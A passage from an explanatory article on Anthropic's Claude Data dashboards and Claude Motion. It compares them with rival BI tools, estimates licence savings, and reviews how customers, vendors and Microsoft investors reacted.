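
Miro also never receives the user's conversation with Claude. If the same is true of dashboards, the analyst in Hex won't see why Claude left Saturday out of the current week. The manager should explain that choice on the page before sending it. The analyst should also check which account Hex uses for the warehouse, because a different login can return different rows.

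A company can test most of this with one small dashboard. If the analyst can open the query in the other program, change a date and get a new number, the hand-off is good enough for further analysis. For an animation, the company can click on the revenue bar in the video editor. If the editor selects the whole picture instead of the bar, Claude has sent finished video, and the company still has to correct any figures in Motion.

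### Opening other programs inside Claude

Since 10 November, partners have also been able to embed their own apps in Claude. *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data* (Vonk, 2026) gives the example of Confluence, a program for shared company documents. A user opens its full editor beside the chat, signed in to their own account. When they ask Claude to change a document and approve the action, the change appears in the editor as Claude makes it.

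This arrangement replaces less than a hand-off does, because the work stays in the program where it started. It is also less tied to Anthropic, because the embedded apps use MCP Apps, an extension of MCP, and can run in any AI application that supports the extension.

A dashboard in Claude Data is harder to move to another tool. Vonk worries that after six months of work, a team's history, comments and shared links will all be in Claude, even if the team can export its files. That is a reason to keep metric definitions outside Claude, where other programs can use them too.

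### How does Claude Data compare with its rivals?

Databricks's Genie, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst and Google's Conversational Analytics in Looker all answer questions asked in ordinary language about the data on their platforms. The table's entries for these products and Power BI describe features available by late 2025, and the vendors have probably added more since.

| Tool | Agreed definitions | Access rules | Testing and version control | Scheduled delivery | Cost of a viewer |
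|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Data | Certified queries (beta) or a connected semantic model | The viewer's own connection, or live sharing (beta) | Edit history | Data refreshes, but no announced delivery of reports | Normally a Claude seat, plus any warehouse charges |
| Power BI reports | Measures in a semantic model | Row-level security and workspace roles | Git, with separate development, test and production copies | Email subscriptions | A paid licence, or none if the company rents enough capacity |
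| Databricks Genie | Metric definitions and example queries | Permissions in Databricks' data catalogue | Test questions with known answers | Email, through Databricks dashboards | No seat fee, but computing charges |
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | A semantic model and verified queries | Snowflake roles and row rules | Model files that teams can keep in Git | Teams build their own | Usage charges |
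| Looker | Metrics written in LookML, Looker's modelling language | Filters for each user | Git and automated data tests | Email and other channels | A user licence, plus a platform fee |

With certified queries, Anthropic is catching up to Snowflake and Genie. Snowflake's verified queries do much the same job, and Genie can mark an answer as trusted when it comes from a query the data team has approved.

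Testing is a bigger gap. Suppose finance decides that a customer is active for 60 days after an order instead of 90, and 40 reports use the metric. In Power BI, a developer can change the measure in a test copy, compare the new numbers with the old ones, and then publish the change to every report built on that model. In Claude Data, a team can use the edit history to undo a bad change to a dashboard, but Anthropic hasn't announced a separate test copy. If 40 dashboards each contain their own query, someone has to find and change each query.

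Scheduled delivery matters to people who never open a dashboard. A Power BI subscription can email a director Monday's sales figures before work. Claude Data refreshes the page, but the director still has to visit it. Claude Tag, the tool for Slack, is a partial substitute. According to Anthropic's *How data-question prompts work*, it can query a warehouse and post a chart with a short answer in a Slack thread, once or on a schedule.

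Claude's main advantage is that it isn't tied to one vendor's platform. A marketing manager could ask for a page that shows advertising costs from BigQuery and deals from Salesforce. Genie and Cortex Analyst are more convenient if all the data is already in Databricks or Snowflake, because the company's permissions and definitions are there too. When a Claude dashboard combines two systems, the company may have no agreed definition that covers both, such as a rule for which deals to credit to which advertisement.

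#### Microsoft Fabric Apps

Microsoft Fabric Apps resemble Claude's dashboards more than ordinary Power BI reports do, because developers write the charts in Fabric Apps as code. Tabular Editor considers Claude's dashboards simpler and more constrained than Fabric Apps, and more focused on analysing and visualising data.

The difference appears when people need to enter or approve data as well as read it. If regional managers have to enter next month's sales targets and the director has to approve them, the company needs forms, storage and rules about who can change what. Anthropic describes an artifact from Claude Code as "a capture of work, not an application" and directs teams that need a hosted tool to their own infrastructure. Artifacts from a chat can store some shared data, but that feature is meant for lighter use than a company's approval process.

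#### OpenAI's nearest equivalent

In late 2025, OpenAI's nearest equivalent was data analysis in ChatGPT, which wrote and ran Python code on a user's files and could draw interactive charts. ChatGPT could also connect to outside services through apps built on MCP. With these features, a user could ask a question and get a chart, but could not create a shared page with its own refresh schedule and certified metrics. OpenAI has released many products since then, so buyers comparing the two companies should check OpenAI's current documentation.

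### What would a company save?

A business intelligence (BI) seat is a licence for one user. Whether Claude Data can replace some BI seats depends partly on who already has a Claude seat.

Take a company with 200 people who only read Power BI reports. In 2025, Microsoft's list price for Power BI Pro was $14 a month for each user, so their licences would cost

200 × $14 = $2,800 a month.

If all 200 already use Claude for other work, the company could save up to $2,800 a month by moving them to Claude Data, minus any extra charges for warehouse queries and Claude usage. If only 50 have Claude, it has to buy 150 more seats. It then breaks even on licences at

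$2,800 ÷ 150 ≈ $18.67 per Claude seat.

At any higher price, the company pays more than before unless those 150 people also use Claude for something else. Moving readers saves no licence fees if the company rents enough Fabric capacity for them to open reports without a Pro licence.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to rebuild and check the reports. A simple sales chart might take a few minutes. A 15-page monthly report with regional permissions and figures that auditors rely on could take weeks, and its readers would gain little from the change.

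### Fewer BI seats or better semantic models?

Claude Data could mean that companies will soon need far fewer BI seats. Most people with a BI licence never build a report. They open a few, look for a number, and ask the data team when they can't find it. If Claude finds the number and shows the query, those people have little reason to learn another program. Live sharing strengthens this argument because colleagues no longer need their own access to the source. Companies may also have dozens of reports that were each requested for one meeting, and temporary Claude dashboards could easily replace them.

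Ruben Van de Voorde and Kurt Buhler of Tabular Editor instead see Claude Dashboards as a new front end, the part of a system that people look at and click on. In their view, the quality of a company's semantic models and how it governs them determine how quickly it can adopt such front ends. Solid data foundations therefore become more important, even if people spend less time in Power BI.

Suppose a company has 30 important metrics and people see them in Power BI, Excel, Slack and Claude. If each front end has its own definitions, the data team has 120 to keep consistent, and each new front end adds 30 more. With one shared semantic model, the team has 30 definitions regardless of the number of front ends.

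These readings conflict less than they seem to, because BI software combines a data model that defines the numbers with reports that display them, and a company could separate the two. Claude Data competes mainly with the reports. A company could cancel many report readers' licenses and spend part of the savings on a better data model.

But Power BI makes that separation difficult. In Bakhshi's set-up, each user still needs a Microsoft account with permission to query the model. A company that follows Tabular Editor's advice may therefore keep paying Microsoft for many people who no longer open Power BI reports. It could save more by moving its definitions to the warehouse, but that is a large project with its own costs.

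Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic gains if companies move money from BI licences to Claude seats, even though it says the products work alongside each other. Tabular Editor sells tools for building semantic models, so it gains if companies invest more in such models. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce, which owns Tableau, want customers to keep their existing BI software.

The argument for semantic models has more evidence so far, because clear definitions made AI models' answers more accurate in controlled tests. No customer seems to have published figures on cancelled BI seats that would support the other reading. Claude Data became generally available less than a month ago, and many companies buy BI software on annual contracts, so any large change would take time to appear.

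In the meantime, a company can check which of its reports people read. If 60 of 100 had no readers in the past three months, it can delete them without buying anything. Among the rest, one-off charts for a single team are the best candidates for Claude Data. Reports that feed payroll, regulatory filings or published accounts should stay where the company can test changes before anyone sees them.

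### Which animation work moves to Claude?

Much of Motion's output probably won't replace animators' work. According to Anthropic, ideas that would work better in motion usually end up as static slides. If so, an animated quarterly report would replace PowerPoint slides rather than a commissioned animation.

Some paid work could also move to Claude Motion, especially animated titles, simple charts and short product walkthroughs. The title of Januschewsky's workshop translates as "After Effects is going on my delete list", referring to Adobe's animation program. That is a reasonable plan for someone who mainly uses After Effects to move text and shapes. But After Effects also does jobs that Motion isn't built for, such as removing an object from footage or tracking a moving car so that a label stays attached to it.

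| Job | Most suitable tool |
|---|---|
| A 30-second summary of quarterly figures | Claude Motion |
| A ten-minute interview with animated captions and charts | A video editor, with clips from Motion |
| A realistic scene in an office that doesn't exist yet | A video generation model |
| A television advertisement with actors | A film crew and a video editor |

The partner list fits this division. Users can take an animation to Adobe or Descript for editing, or to companies such as Runway and Luma AI for generated footage. Higgsfield is both a partner and a competitor, because its Vibe Motion also uses Claude to make animations from code. It gains customers if people bring Motion animations to its video tools, but could lose some who no longer need Vibe Motion.

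Clients' use of Motion may affect freelance designers before they can use it themselves, since it is available only on Team and Enterprise plans. A company that used to order ten short explainers a year might make eight itself and hire a designer for the two that customers will see. The designer would have less routine work, but the client might want animations it previously couldn't afford. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

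### How have customers, vendors and investors responded?

Public reactions from customers are mostly first impressions. Van de Voorde and Buhler said the October tools were not yet ready for production but were "clearly evidence of things to come". Vonk had not tried the November tools when he wrote about them. He planned to use them outside the office but didn't know whether his employer would allow them.

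Anthropic supports its case with results from its own staff. Vonk reports the company's claim that its legal team used Claude to build a review tool that cut the time for checking marketing material from three days to 24 hours, but he notes that Anthropic gives no method or sample size. The example is also weak evidence about BI, because the tool reviews text and doesn't report metrics.

The vendors' visible response has been to cooperate. Eight analytics and research companies accepted dashboards from the first day, Tableau has a connector, and Microsoft runs the server that made Bakhshi's test possible. They may still see a threat. If a customer's staff now ask their questions in Claude, a BI vendor can remain the source of the numbers by connecting to it, but risks losing those users completely if it doesn't.

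Investors treated the November launch as a challenge to Microsoft. International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 2%. According to The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*, Anthropic's latest push into business software "rattled Microsoft investors".

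The timing suggests that the launch contributed to the fall. 财联社 reported that the shares dropped more than 3% during the day on news of the release and closed 2.2% lower. But the fall can't show what investors think of Claude Data, because Anthropic released Sheets and Whiteboards at the same time and press coverage concentrated on office software. *Claude now has its own workplace tools* (Simons, 2026), for example, described the launch as an attempt to take on Microsoft Office and Google Workspace, a comparison in which Excel matters far more than Power BI.

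Other news also affects share prices. Anthropic began presenting its planned share sale to investors on the same day, according to 虎嗅网's *Claude上线白板和表格，把打工人当甲方伺候* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. It planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $58 billion to $64 billion. Some investors may have sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's. Microsoft's shares fell again later that week, and Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Stocks Fall 2.5% Toward $520 as Anthropic Pressures Azure*, gave questions about data-centre spending as a second reason.

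A fall of 2.2% isn't very unusual. If a share's daily changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5%, it will fall by at least that much on about 7% of trading days, or 18 days a year. To estimate the effect of a launch, analysts would first subtract the change they would expect given how the rest of the market moved that day. Even then, they couldn't tell how much of the remainder was due to each of Sheets, Whiteboards and Data.

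Professional investors disagreed about what the launch meant for Microsoft. Bill Ackman, founder of the investment firm Pershing Square, remained positive about the company, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新品引发微软股价下跌 但阿克曼仍看好其前景* (2026).

Usage is a better measure of competition than a share price. The Information reported that Microsoft's internal data shows the use of Claude inside Office apps stalling against Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant. Microsoft has an interest in that finding. The data covers Claude's use within Microsoft's programs, so it would miss a manager who has stopped opening Power BI and now asks Claude for a dashboard.
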